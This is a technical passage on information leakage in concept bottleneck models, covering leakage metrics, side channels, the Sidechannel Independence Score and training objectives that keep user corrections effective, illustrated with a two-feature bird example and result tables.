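Parisini and colleagues define two kinds of leakage and a score for each. Task leakage is extra information about the label in a concept's score, compared with the concept's true value. For concept i, with true value c_i, predicted score ĉ_i and label y, the score is

CTL_i = max(0, I(ĉ_i;y)/H(y) − I(c_i;y)/H(y)).

In the bird example, the chest score determines the species, so it carries all 0.811 bits of information about whether the bird is an A. The true chest value carries only 0.311 bits. CTL is therefore (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811 = 0.62, meaning 62% of the information needed to identify the species has leaked into the score.

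Inter-concept leakage is extra information that concept scores contain about one another. For concepts i and j, the score is

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i;ĉ_j)/√(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i;c_j)/√(H(c_i)·H(c_j))).

We can calculate ICL for the birds by adding "yellow eyebrow" to the concept set and assuming its score is always right. The true features are independent, so the second term is 0. The chest score reveals the eyebrow for every striped bird and gives no information about it for the others, so the two scores share 0.5 bits of information. The chest score has an entropy of 1.5 bits and the eyebrow score 1 bit, so ICL is 0.5/√1.5, or 0.41.

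A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. Real scores take many values, so Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring data points.

CTL can be 0 even when the model has learned a concept badly. If the "striped chest" score depended only on the eyebrow, it would carry 0.311 bits about the species, the same as the true chest value, so CTL would be 0. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem because it would be only 50%, so the two measures need to be read together.

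### Models that look the same by accuracy

To test their scores, Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that had nearly identical accuracy before their concepts were corrected but different accuracy afterward. They measured the effect of correction with an intervention score, which is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concept values minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when every concept is set to its true value. A score of 0.30 means that the model's label predictor is 30 percentage points less accurate than the one trained on true values.

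| Dataset | Models | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table of numbers | Soft, λ = 5 / logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% / 99.5% | 99.0% / 99.1% | 0.00 / 0.30 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | Logit, λ = 5 / logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 96.5% / 96.5% | 0.00 / 0.14 |
| 3dshapes (solid shapes) | Soft, λ = 0.1 / soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0.00 / 0.67 |

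In the last pair, both models got every concept and label right, but one lost two thirds of its accuracy when it received true concept values. CTL and ICL together identified the leakier model in each pair.

Results were weaker on real images. Parisini and colleagues trained soft and logit CBMs with a range of λ values on CUB and on HAM10K, a set of skin-lesion images with 18 annotated attributes and a benign or malignant label. CTL's correlation with the intervention score was 0.72 on CUB and 0.49 on HAM10K, and ICL's was 0.67 and 0.41. Squaring CTL's correlations shows that it accounts for about half of the variation in intervention score among the CUB models and about a quarter among the HAM10K models. CTL is therefore good enough to help a builder choose between designs, but it can't replace testing the corrections themselves.

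### Other measures and what they miss

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a single quantity for the whole concept set:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C).

This is the information the scores add about the label for someone who already knows all the true concept values. A builder can estimate it with the cross-entropy comparison described earlier, using the scores in place of the photograph. For the birds with only "striped chest" on the list, the result is 0.5 bits, which is as much as the photograph could have added.

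The two approaches give different results once "yellow eyebrow" is added to the list. The true concepts now determine the species, so the scores can't add any information about it, and Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 0. The chest score still reveals the eyebrow, and its CTL is still 0.62. For the same reason, their measure would be 0 for every model on the processed version of CUB, where the concept values identify the species. Their measure is the right one for testing whether a model uses anything beyond its whole concept set. CTL is more useful to someone about to correct one concept, who needs to know what else that concept's score contains.

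Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure only on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The estimates generally followed the amount of leakage, but a few were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. Results also depended on the type of classifier.

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced two older measures, which detect information about other concepts rather than about the label. The oracle impurity score uses a small network for each pair of concepts to test whether one concept's score predicts the second concept better than the first concept's true value does. The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread across several scores that should be unrelated to it. Parisini and colleagues found that both measures were well above zero even for hard CBMs, which they regard as free of leakage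 by construction. The oracle score's correlation with the intervention score was 0.44 on CUB and −0.06 on HAM10K.

Almudévar and colleagues had better results with the oracle score. Across five datasets, its rank correlation with the hidden information they measured directly was between 0.66 and 0.90. They compared architectures, some of which leaked far more than others, so the differences were probably easier to detect.

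*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a behavioural test for leakage that doesn't require estimating information, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so if the model still predicts species better than chance, information must have leaked through the concept scores. The test shows how much leakage a design permits, which may be more than a model trained on unshuffled labels would use.

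CTL and ICL examine only the concept scores, so they miss information that reaches the label predictor another way. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both metrics for four architectures. An ordinary CBM had a CTL of 0.052, while an energy-based CBM had a CTL of 0.002 and an ICL of zero. The energy-based model looked almost free of leakage because it predicted the label from the image and did not need the concept scores. *CBM-Bench* also uses CTL to measure leakage, so the same caution applies to its results. Before relying on either metric, a builder has to check that the concept scores are the label predictor's only input.

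### What corrections can and cannot reveal

If a label predictor uses each score only as an estimate of its concept, replacing the scores with true values should not make it less accurate. When accuracy falls after these corrections, the label predictor must have been using something that the corrections removed. Parisini and colleagues therefore regard poor intervention results as proof of leakage. The proof depends on correct annotations and on replacement values similar to those in the label predictor's training data, because an unfamiliar value can cause errors even if nothing has leaked.

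Good intervention results are much weaker evidence about leakage than bad ones. In the bird example, the model is 75% accurate after corrections, and so is the best predictor trained on true chest values, so the intervention score is 0 even though the CTL is 0.62. The leakage is visible only in the drop from the original 100% accuracy. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because hidden information can shift many predictions slightly without changing the top label.

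Some architectures respond well to corrections because correcting a concept doesn't remove the hidden information. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's predicted probability. When a user sets "striped chest" to "present", the label predictor receives the whole "present" vector. But the model computed that vector from the photograph, so the vector can still contain information about the eyebrow. A CEM could therefore identify every bird correctly after the correction while relying mostly on information unrelated to the chest.

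Parisini and colleagues found CEMs with severe leakage and intervention scores near zero. In some of them, the vector for the correct value contained more information about the label than the vector for the wrong value. This "alignment leakage", as they call it, was strongest in models trained with corrections. A correction then helps partly because it selects the vector with more hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga would count a reliable improvement as a success, and calls some leakage of this kind benign, but such leakage does not help a user who wants to know what the prediction depended on.

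The cancer-treatment example of Parisini and colleagues shows how hidden information can lead to the wrong treatment. Suppose the score for "high tumour grade" is 0.9 when the cancer has spread and 0.7 when it has not, and the label predictor recommends treatment for metastatic cancer above 0.8. A pathologist examines a tumour that has not spread, agrees that the grade is high, and sets the score to 1. The recommendation changes to treatment for metastatic cancer, although the pathologist was right about the grade and the screen showed nothing about metastases. This can happen only if the biopsy image contains some sign associated with spread, since otherwise the score could not carry information about it.

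### Four causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues identify four causes of leakage, and a model's builder can control most of them. One is a low λ, which gives the concept loss too little weight. Another is a score that can carry more information than the concept needs, such as an unbounded logit for a yes-or-no property. At every λ they tried, logit models had a higher minimum leakage than soft models.

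A label predictor that is too simple, like the linear one that could not identify species B from its two true concepts, also causes leakage. Under joint training, the concept encoder can learn to compute the combination itself and encode it in a score. When Parisini and colleagues gave linear predictors tasks of this sort, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons. A linear layer is easy to inspect, but its simplicity may lead to scores that no longer match their concepts.

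The remaining cause is an incomplete concept set. To measure its effect, the researchers removed concepts from five datasets and trained a label predictor on the true values of the rest.

| Dataset | Concepts removed | Ceiling with all concepts | Ceiling after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table of numbers | 1 of 3 | 100% | 78.6% |
| dSprites | 2 of 5 | 100% | 74.9% |
| 3dshapes | 2 of 6 | 100% | 65.5% |
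| CUB | 90 of 112 | 100% | 83.6% |
| HAM10K | 8 of 18 | 99.9% | 84.0% |

They then trained soft CBMs on the full and reduced sets, with low, intermediate and high λ. Leakage was higher with the reduced set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. At low λ, models trained on the reduced set predicted labels about as well as those trained on the full set, because leakage made up for the missing concepts, but at high λ they were less accurate.

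Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task does not suit a concept-based approach with the existing data if even a very flexible label predictor performs poorly on the true concepts and no more annotations are available. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes from the same finding that concept-based models in this situation need some leakage.

### Remedies inside the bottleneck

The simplest remedy is to convert each concept score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. In the bird example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, so the eyebrow signal disappears. Parisini and colleagues found that CTL and ICL were close to zero for the hard CBMs they tested.

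Those models also used independent training, which matters as much as the rounding. Suppose a jointly trained encoder could output only 0 or 1, and gave a striped chest a 1 only if the eyebrow was yellow. It would be wrong about the chest for a quarter of the birds, but those errors would carry the hidden signal that lets the model identify every bird's species. Independent training removes the incentive for such errors, but it doesn't ensure that a concept prediction depends on the right part of the picture. Saralajew and colleagues point out that on CUB, a set of binary values can still identify the species if the encoder has learned the concept labels that all birds of a species share.

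A less drastic remedy is to increase λ, the weight on the concept loss. This pushes 0.7 and 0.9 closer together, but the label predictor can still use a gap between 0.98 and 0.99 to separate the two groups of birds if it gives that gap enough weight. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose, then levelled off above zero. Training became unreliable at very high values. On the synthetic table of numbers, only three of five runs exceeded 90% label accuracy once λ reached 10, and on 3dshapes leakage rose again.

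Almudévar and colleagues address the gap itself. Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty on I(Z_j;X|C_j), the information that the score Z_j contains about the picture beyond the true value of its concept. For yes-or-no concepts, every score has a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Up to constant factors, training minimises

L_y + β·L_c + γ·Σ_j (z_j − t_j)²,

where z_j is the score before noise, t_j is its target, and β and γ set the weights of the two concept terms. All striped chests should now score 3, whatever the eyebrow looks like. The model also adds random noise to each score, which makes small remaining differences hard to use.

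To test the penalty, they left some attributes out of the concept set and measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those attributes, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table compares an ordinary CBM with a Minimal CBM at the strongest penalty they tried.

| Dataset | Hidden information: CBM / Minimal CBM | Label accuracy: CBM / Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% / 0.0% | 99.9% / 24.9% |
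| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% / 17.6% | 73.8% / 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% / 2.4% | 77.6% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% / 0.7% | 91.1% / 88.7% |

On the simple objects, the penalty removed all the hidden information that Almudévar and colleagues measured, and label accuracy fell sharply because the concepts contain little information about the label. On CIFAR-10 the penalty removed almost none, and they acknowledge that complete removal is difficult for varied images. Concept accuracy hardly changed. On CUB, it fell from 96.3% to 95.8%.

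The measure can also miss leakage, because it covers the left-out attributes but not the label. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured hidden information fell to 2.5%, yet the model still predicted every label correctly. Models restricted to sampled yes-or-no concept values predicted only about 30% correctly. The concept scores must therefore still have carried nearly all the information about the label.

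Ordinary CBMs sometimes became less accurate as users corrected more concepts. Minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally gave the best results, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where no model had leaked much, the methods performed about equally. The builder still has to choose γ, and the attributes missing from a real concept set are usually unlabelled, so nobody can directly measure how much information about them remains. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using the oracle impurity score as a guide.

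Removing leakage doesn't make the concept set more complete. If the task also needs the eyebrow, a model whose "striped chest" score has no leakage will still classify only three quarters of the birds correctly. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work put the missing information in a separate unit, which would be a side channel.

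## Choosing between a strict model and one with a side channel

A side channel can recover the accuracy that a model loses when its concept set is incomplete, but users can no longer be sure that the named concepts account for the whole prediction. Some designs let builders limit the side channel or switch it off.

### Six designs

The table lists the main designs roughly from strict to permissive.

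| Design | What the label predictor receives | Where unnamed information can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM, trained independently | A 0 or 1 for each concept | Patterns in the concept encoder's errors |
| Soft CBM, trained jointly | A graded score for each concept | Small differences between scores |
| Autoregressive CBM with a side channel | A 0 or 1 for each concept, plus unlabelled 0-or-1 units | The unlabelled units, which the user can switch off |
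| Post-hoc CBM with a residual | Concept scores; a separate network adds its own output to the result | The added output |
| Hybrid CBM | Concept scores plus unlabelled graded units | The unlabelled units |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | A vector for each concept | The vectors themselves |

Havasi and colleagues introduced the autoregressive CBM, which predicts concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions for each new one. Suppose a bird's wings must be either black or brown, and a blurred photograph makes each equally likely. A hard CBM that treats the two concepts as independent gives a 25% probability to wings that are both colours and another 25% to wings that are neither, so half the weight in its average goes to impossible combinations. An autoregressive model predicts one colour and then rules out the other.

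For bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues gave this model a side channel of 100 unlabelled units. To switch it off, they replaced the units' values with predictions from a small network trained on the concepts alone. The label then depends on the photograph only through the named concepts.

A post-hoc CBM adds concepts to a network that is already trained. In the version with a residual, a simple predictor turns the concept scores into a score for each label, and a separate network adds its own contribution to that score. Because the two parts are added, a builder can inspect or remove the separate network's contribution. A Hybrid CBM instead feeds the concept scores and the unlabelled units into the same label predictor.

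A CEM has no separate unit to remove, because the unnamed information sits in the vectors that represent the concepts. The CEMs that Espinosa Zarlenga tested used vectors of 16 numbers, so a model with 22 concepts passed on 352 numbers instead of 22.

The order in the table is approximate. An autoregressive CBM with its side channel switched off is stricter than a soft joint CBM, whose leakage can't be switched off.

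### What strictness costs

A strict model can lose accuracy even when its concept set is complete. Havasi and colleagues compared designs on the processed version of CUB, where the 112 concepts determine the species. The concept column gives the share of photographs for which the model got every concept right.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
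| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the most accurate soft model and predicted the concepts far better. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of hard scores, because the hard models also had a two-layer label predictor instead of a linear layer and trained for at least 150 passes through the data instead of 60. Havasi and colleagues report that training took about 53 minutes for a soft model and 4.6 hours for the autoregressive one. Adding the side channel took only about 15 minutes more.

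A strict model usually loses more accuracy when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft CBMs on CUB with progressively fewer concepts and found that accuracy fell most under the regimes that limit leakage, such as independent training. With 22 concepts, the independent model correctly identified 47.6% of birds, compared with 73.3% for a Hybrid CBM.

Missing information probably explains only part of that gap. When Parisini and colleagues cut CUB to 22 concepts, a label predictor given the true concept values still got 83.6% of labels right. Their 22 concepts may have been more informative than Espinosa Zarlenga's, but accuracy that high suggests that many of the strict model's errors come from wrongly predicted concepts or from a label predictor that is too simple. A builder could reduce those errors without adding a side channel.

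Kalampalikis and colleagues measured how much performance a model loses by being strict, using the four tasks from their ceiling test. Their model, CREAM, follows a graph in which the builder specifies which concepts may influence which labels. On the shorter clothing list, this restriction was enough to stop the leakage they found in an ordinary CBM.

| Task | CREAM without side channel | CREAM with side channel |
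|---|---|---|
| Clothing, shorter list | 57.1% | 92.4% |
| Clothing, longer list | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Smiling (CelebA) | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The side channel added 35 points with the shorter list of clothing concepts and less than 2 points on every other task. Adding three concepts about the season to that list closed almost the whole gap without a side channel. This case was unusually easy because the researchers chose the seasons to separate the remaining kinds of clothing, but it shows that a builder should look for missing concepts before adding a side channel.

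Strictness can also reduce a language model's performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual that holds whatever the concepts miss. Removing the residual lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, from about 0.36 to 0.31. The developers kept the residual, partly because they could not tell how this loss would grow in larger models.

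*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes narrowing the gap without a side channel by distillation, training the concept model to imitate an opaque one. Distillation can help the label predictor use the concepts better, but it cannot add information the concepts lack, except through leakage.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

A model with a side channel may use it for every prediction or almost never. Debot and Marra measure this by comparing two ways of running the same model. In default mode, the side channel's values, z, depend on the input x:

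p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c,z), summed over c and z.

In bottleneck mode, they come from a distribution that is the same for every input:

p(ȳ|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z) · p(y|c,z).

Bottleneck mode changes only one thing, replacing p(z|x) with p(z). The side channel then contains nothing about the particular photograph, so the label can depend on the photograph only through the concepts. The simplest choice for p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over the training data, but the builder can also train p(z) along with the rest of the model.

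The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs that get the same label in both modes:

SIS = (1/N) · Σ 1[y_x = ȳ_x],

where N is the number of test inputs and the bracket counts 1 when the labels match and 0 when they differ. A score of 1 means that switching off the side channel never changes the label.

The precision of the estimated score depends on the number of inputs, N. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability of an error of ε or more to 2·exp(−2Nε²). For 60% agreement on 1,000 inputs, they give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, which is too narrow. Setting the bound to 5% gives an ε of about 0.043, so the interval should be 55.7% to 64.3%. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would require about 4,600 inputs.

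SIS also limits how much accuracy the side channel can add. Whenever default mode is right and bottleneck mode is wrong, their labels differ, so default accuracy can exceed bottleneck accuracy by at most 1 − SIS. If the concepts alone give 60% accuracy and the builder wants 92%, the side channel must change the label for at least 32% of inputs, however the model is trained.

This way of measuring interpretability fits a definition in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025). A function is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs in human terms, reaches the same results. If this holds for only some inputs, the function is partially interpretable. Marra also co-wrote the paper, so both sides of the dispute over partial explanations agree at least that interpretability comes in degrees.

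### A high score can hide an unused concept

The two-feature birds show a weakness of SIS. Suppose only "striped chest" is on the concept list, and consider two models that identify every bird correctly:

- The side channel of the "eyebrow model" detects the eyebrow, and its label predictor answers "A" when the chest is striped and the eyebrow is yellow.
- The side channel of the "copying model" works out the species by itself, and its label predictor copies the answer and ignores the chest.

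In bottleneck mode, the copying model gives every bird a 25% probability of being an A, so it always answers "not A". This matches its default answer for 75% of birds. The eyebrow model gives plain-chested birds a probability of 0% and striped ones 50%. Whichever way it breaks that tie, its answers also match for 75% of birds. Both models have an SIS of 0.75, although the eyebrow model uses the named concept for every bird and the copying model never does.

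Kalampalikis and colleagues use a different measure, Concept Channel Importance (CCI), which distinguishes these two models. It compares how much the concepts and the side channel each reduce the model's prediction error. Each one's contribution depends on whether the other is already available, so CCI averages the two cases. In the eyebrow model, the concept removes 0.311 bits of uncertainty when the side channel's value is hidden and 0.5 bits when it is known, an average of about 0.405. The side channel's average is the same, so the concept's share, CCI, is 0.5. In the copying model, the concept contributes nothing, so CCI is 0.

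But CCI can be high even when the side channel determines many labels. On the shorter clothing list, CREAM had a CCI of 0.80, well above the minimum of 0.5 that Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend. If its concept-only predictions stay within the 60% ceiling, the side channel must still change about a third of the labels. Shuffling the side channel's values between pictures reduced accuracy by 35 points, which fits that estimate. A builder should therefore report both CCI, which measures whether the model uses its concepts, and SIS, which measures how often those concepts would have been enough.

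### When a simple label predictor needs a side channel

Debot and Marra distinguish between interpretable representations, which rule out any use of a side channel, and an interpretable function. A function is interpretable if a person can follow how the label predictor gets from its inputs to the label, as with a linear layer, a logic rule or a small decision tree. A strict CBM with a neural network as its label predictor has interpretable representations but not an interpretable function. Adding a side channel to a CBM with a linear label predictor keeps the function interpretable but adds inputs that have no human meaning.

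Making the function simpler can force the model to rely more on its side channel. Debot and Marra give the example of exclusive or (XOR), "one or the other but not both", which is the rule for species B in the ceiling test. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear predictor gets at least a quarter of the birds wrong, even with both concepts on the list.

A side channel can solve this with two units. One is active when the chest is striped and the eyebrow is not yellow, and the other is active when the chest is plain and the eyebrow is yellow. The linear layer adds them and classifies every bird correctly. The side channel supplies combinations of concepts that the linear layer could not form, but no information that the concepts lacked.

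Havasi and colleagues' completeness score would not reveal this reliance. It divides the information that the concepts carry about the label by the information that the concepts and the input carry together:

C = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X).

For species B, completeness is 1 because the two concepts determine the label. SIS is at most 0.75 because bottleneck mode is wrong for at least a quarter of the birds. When completeness is high and SIS is low, the builder should try a more flexible label predictor before searching for new concepts. A decision tree with three yes-or-no questions would classify these birds perfectly and still be easy to read.

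Some models, such as the concept memory reasoner, use the side channel to choose which of their learned logic rules to apply to each input. The user can read the rule and see the concept values, but can't see why the model chose that rule. In the extreme case, the rule is "always answer yes", and the prediction doesn't depend on the concepts at all.

### Penalising reliance on the side channel

Debot and Marra also use the comparison between the two modes during training. For each training example, the model maximises

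log p(y|c,x) + α·log p(c|x) − β·DIV,

where DIV measures how far apart the label probabilities in the two modes are. The weight α sets the importance of predicting the concepts, and β sets the price of relying on the side channel. With β at zero, only accuracy matters. As β rises, the model uses the side channel only where it improves the label prediction enough to justify the penalty.

The experiments used two tasks. On CelebA, the models predicted whether a person was male, young or attractive from the other facial attributes, which are not enough to determine the answer. In MNIST-Addition, the input is two handwritten digits and the label is their sum. The concepts identify both digits, so they are enough to determine the sum. All models used hard (0 or 1) concept scores, and the concept encoder was not trained on label errors, which limits how much other information can leak through the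 scores.

Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS on both tasks, even the MNIST-Addition models whose neural label predictor could have computed the sum from the concepts. Nothing in their training favoured the named concepts over the side channel. With the penalty, these MNIST-Addition models were highly accurate and hardly used the side channel. A model can therefore rely on a side channel even when the concepts are sufficient, and a builder who adds one as a precaution should expect the model to use it.

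On MNIST-Addition, models with linear label predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both. The cause is the same as in the XOR example. These models make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible sum, and no linear layer can compute from the digits whether the sum is exactly 5. The concept memory reasoner also failed at first, although its rules could in principle express the answer. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence.

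On CelebA, the penalty can have very little effect on accuracy. The most accurate Hybrid CBM with a linear label predictor reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unlabelled units, whereas with it they belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". Weight size is an imperfect guide to influence, though, because a concept score is always 0 or 1 while an unlabelled unit can take much larger or smaller values, so SIS is a more direct test.

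The penalty also made the models more responsive to corrections, because they had to rely more on their concepts and less on their side channels.

### Dropping the side channel at random

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit reliance on the side channel more simply. During training, they switch it off entirely at random with probability p, so the model has to learn to predict from the concepts alone. They recommend choosing the smallest p that keeps CCI above 0.5 without losing much accuracy, and suggest starting with p = 0.8.

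On the shorter clothing list, CREAM stayed about as accurate as an opaque network even when p was close to 1. The side channel had learned to supply mainly what the concepts lacked. It has one unit for each kind of clothing. The units for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts cannot separate from similar items, varied a lot between pictures, while the units for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify, hardly varied.

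The choice of p matters more as the concept list gets shorter, and a builder who looks only at accuracy would miss this. On CUB, removing up to 55% of the concepts hardly changed accuracy. But with p at 0.1, CCI fell below 0.5 once about 40% of the concepts were gone, while with p at 0.8 it stayed above 0.5 even with about 90% gone.

Debot and Marra compared a version of this method with their penalty on CelebA, using a Hybrid CBM. Random dropping raised SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, while the penalty could raise it further. This fits the two training objectives. Random dropping rewards good predictions from the concepts alone but lets the model use the side channel whenever it is on, while the penalty applies whenever the predictions with the channel on and off disagree. Random dropping is therefore reasonable for a builder who wants to keep as much accuracy as possible,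 and the penalty suits one who will accept some loss of accuracy for more independence.

### When strictness is worth its price

When a strict model and a leaky one can both give only partial explanations, Espinosa Zarlenga prefers the leaky one because it is more accurate. This preference assumes that a large loss of accuracy is highly undesirable even if it makes the model more interpretable, and Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in support.

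*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. In one, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for an AI system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. In general, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the system allocated something scarce. But when they had to trade explainability against accuracy, they put accuracy first, most strongly under those same conditions.

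In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, two 18-member citizens' juries in the UK spent five days comparing three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but in the other scenarios they valued explainability at least as much, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their prospects.

This evidence supports Espinosa Zarlenga's assumption for medicine, but less strongly in other fields. It also concerns attitudes towards systems that people had only read or heard about. Preferring the more accurate system is reasonable if it is as accurate in use as in tests, which is hard to judge when part of the model is opaque.

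Rudin (2018) argues the opposite in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, saying that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand in full and that the supposed trade-off with accuracy is often a myth. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes was equally accurate.

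Rudin's claim is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests. A concept bottleneck gives the label predictor such variables, so a simple predictor may well be good enough at that stage. But this does not solve the problem of missing concepts. Rudin's answer to missing information is to improve the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reworking the data led to significant improvements. The seasonal concepts in the clothing task had a similar effect. Improving the data in this way is not possible when nobody can name the missing concept or afford to annotate it.

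Rudin gives another reason to prefer a strict model, one that Espinosa Zarlenga's comparison leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, so judges have to do that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a transparent model they could see it. The same applies to the cancer-treatment model whose concepts do not cover whether the cancer has spread. If the model is strict, an oncologist knows that the recommendation does not account for metastases and can add that information. If it has a side channel, the recommendation may already reflect signs of spread in the biopsy image, and the oncologist cannot tell whether adding the information would count it twice.

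This advantage depends on each concept score measuring the concept it is named after. *Clarity* (2026) warns that a concept model can make accurate predictions, each using only a few concepts, and still get those concepts wrong.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Applied to side channels, the rule would favour the strict version of CREAM for recognising smiles, where the side channel adds 0.2 points, and probably for birds, where it adds 1.8. It would permit a side channel with the shorter list of clothing concepts if nobody could add to the list.

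A builder who adds a side channel can still show the user two predictions, one made with the side channel and one made from the named concepts alone. If they agree, the named concepts would have been enough to produce the label, although the model may not have used them. If they disagree, the user knows that the label made with the side channel depends on something the explanation does not name, and can check the case more carefully or use the concept-only prediction.

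## Training a model with extra information so that corrections still help

A side channel can make up for missing concepts, but it can also make a user's corrections useless. In the copying model described above, the side channel predicts the species by itself, so changing the score for "striped chest" never changes the label. The eyebrow model is just as accurate, and it does respond when someone corrects that score. Espinosa Zarlenga's position paper proposes a definition that should distinguish these two kinds of model, and a training loss that should favour the kind that responds to corrections.

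### Sufficiency and localisation

The definition of benign leakage divides a model's representation of each concept into two parts. A correction of concept i overwrites the concept component, C̄_i, and leaves the residual, R_i, as it was. In a Hybrid CBM, the concept component is the concept's score, and the residual is the side channel, which all the concepts share. R stands for all the residuals together, Ĉ for the whole representation, and the subscript −i for "every concept except i". Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

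- Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The residual carries all the information about the label that the input contains and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: I(Y;C̄_i|R_i,Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y;C_i|C_−i). The concept component adds as much information about the label to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

In the two-feature bird example, species A has both a striped chest and a yellow eyebrow, but only "striped chest" is on the concept list. When the chest score also carried the eyebrow signal, as 0.9 or 0.7, setting it to 1 erased that signal, and accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. If the chest score is instead only 1 or 0, a side-channel unit can carry the eyebrow signal, with 1 meaning yellow. The label predictor then predicts "A" when both are 1. A user who sets "striped chest" to its true value overwrites only the chest score, so the eyebrow signal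 remains and accuracy stays at 100%.

Corrections can also fix this model's mistakes. If the concept encoder misreads the chest of one bird in ten, the model classifies 95% of birds correctly, because the chest affects the answer only for the half with yellow eyebrows. Correcting those errors brings accuracy back to 100%.

This model meets the sufficiency condition exactly. Given the true chest value, the photograph adds 0.5 bits of information about the species, and so does the eyebrow unit. The two sides of the localisation condition differ, even though the model behaves ideally. The true chest value provides 0.311 bits about the species on its own but 0.5 bits when the eyebrow value is already known, because the species depends on the combination. If each of the four combinations were a separate species, both sides would be 1 bit.

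The copying model also meets the sufficiency condition, since a side channel that holds the species holds everything the concepts lack. But it fails localisation in the opposite direction, because the chest score adds 0 bits instead of 0.311 once the side channel has given the species. A builder should therefore check which side is larger. If a concept component adds too little, that suggests the residual already supplies the concept's information. Adding more than expected may only mean that named and unnamed features work in combination.

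Both conditions concern the information that reaches the label predictor, but the predictor may still use that information badly. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore describes benign leakage as necessary for a model to be accurate and intervenable, but does not claim that it is enough. Verghese and colleagues later proved that corrections can do great harm even when both conditions hold almost exactly.

### Training on corrected concepts

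To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the label loss after setting every concept to its true value:

L_int = E[L_y(f(g(x | C := c)), y)].

Here g(x | C := c) is the concept encoder's output with all the concepts corrected and the side channel unchanged. The full objective is L_y + λ_c·L_c + λ_int·L_int, where λ_c and λ_int weight the concept loss and the new term. For each training photograph, the model predicts the label once from its own concept scores and once from the true values. The second prediction requires only running the label predictor again, and adding it to a concept embedding model (CEM) made training take about 10% longer.

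In the bird example, if the eyebrow signal is in the chest score, correcting the chest gives every striped bird a score of 1, which erases that signal. No label predictor can then bring the average loss below 0.5 bits. If the signal is in the side channel, L_int can fall to zero. Minimizing L_int therefore favors storing the missing information in the side channel, where corrections do not reach it.

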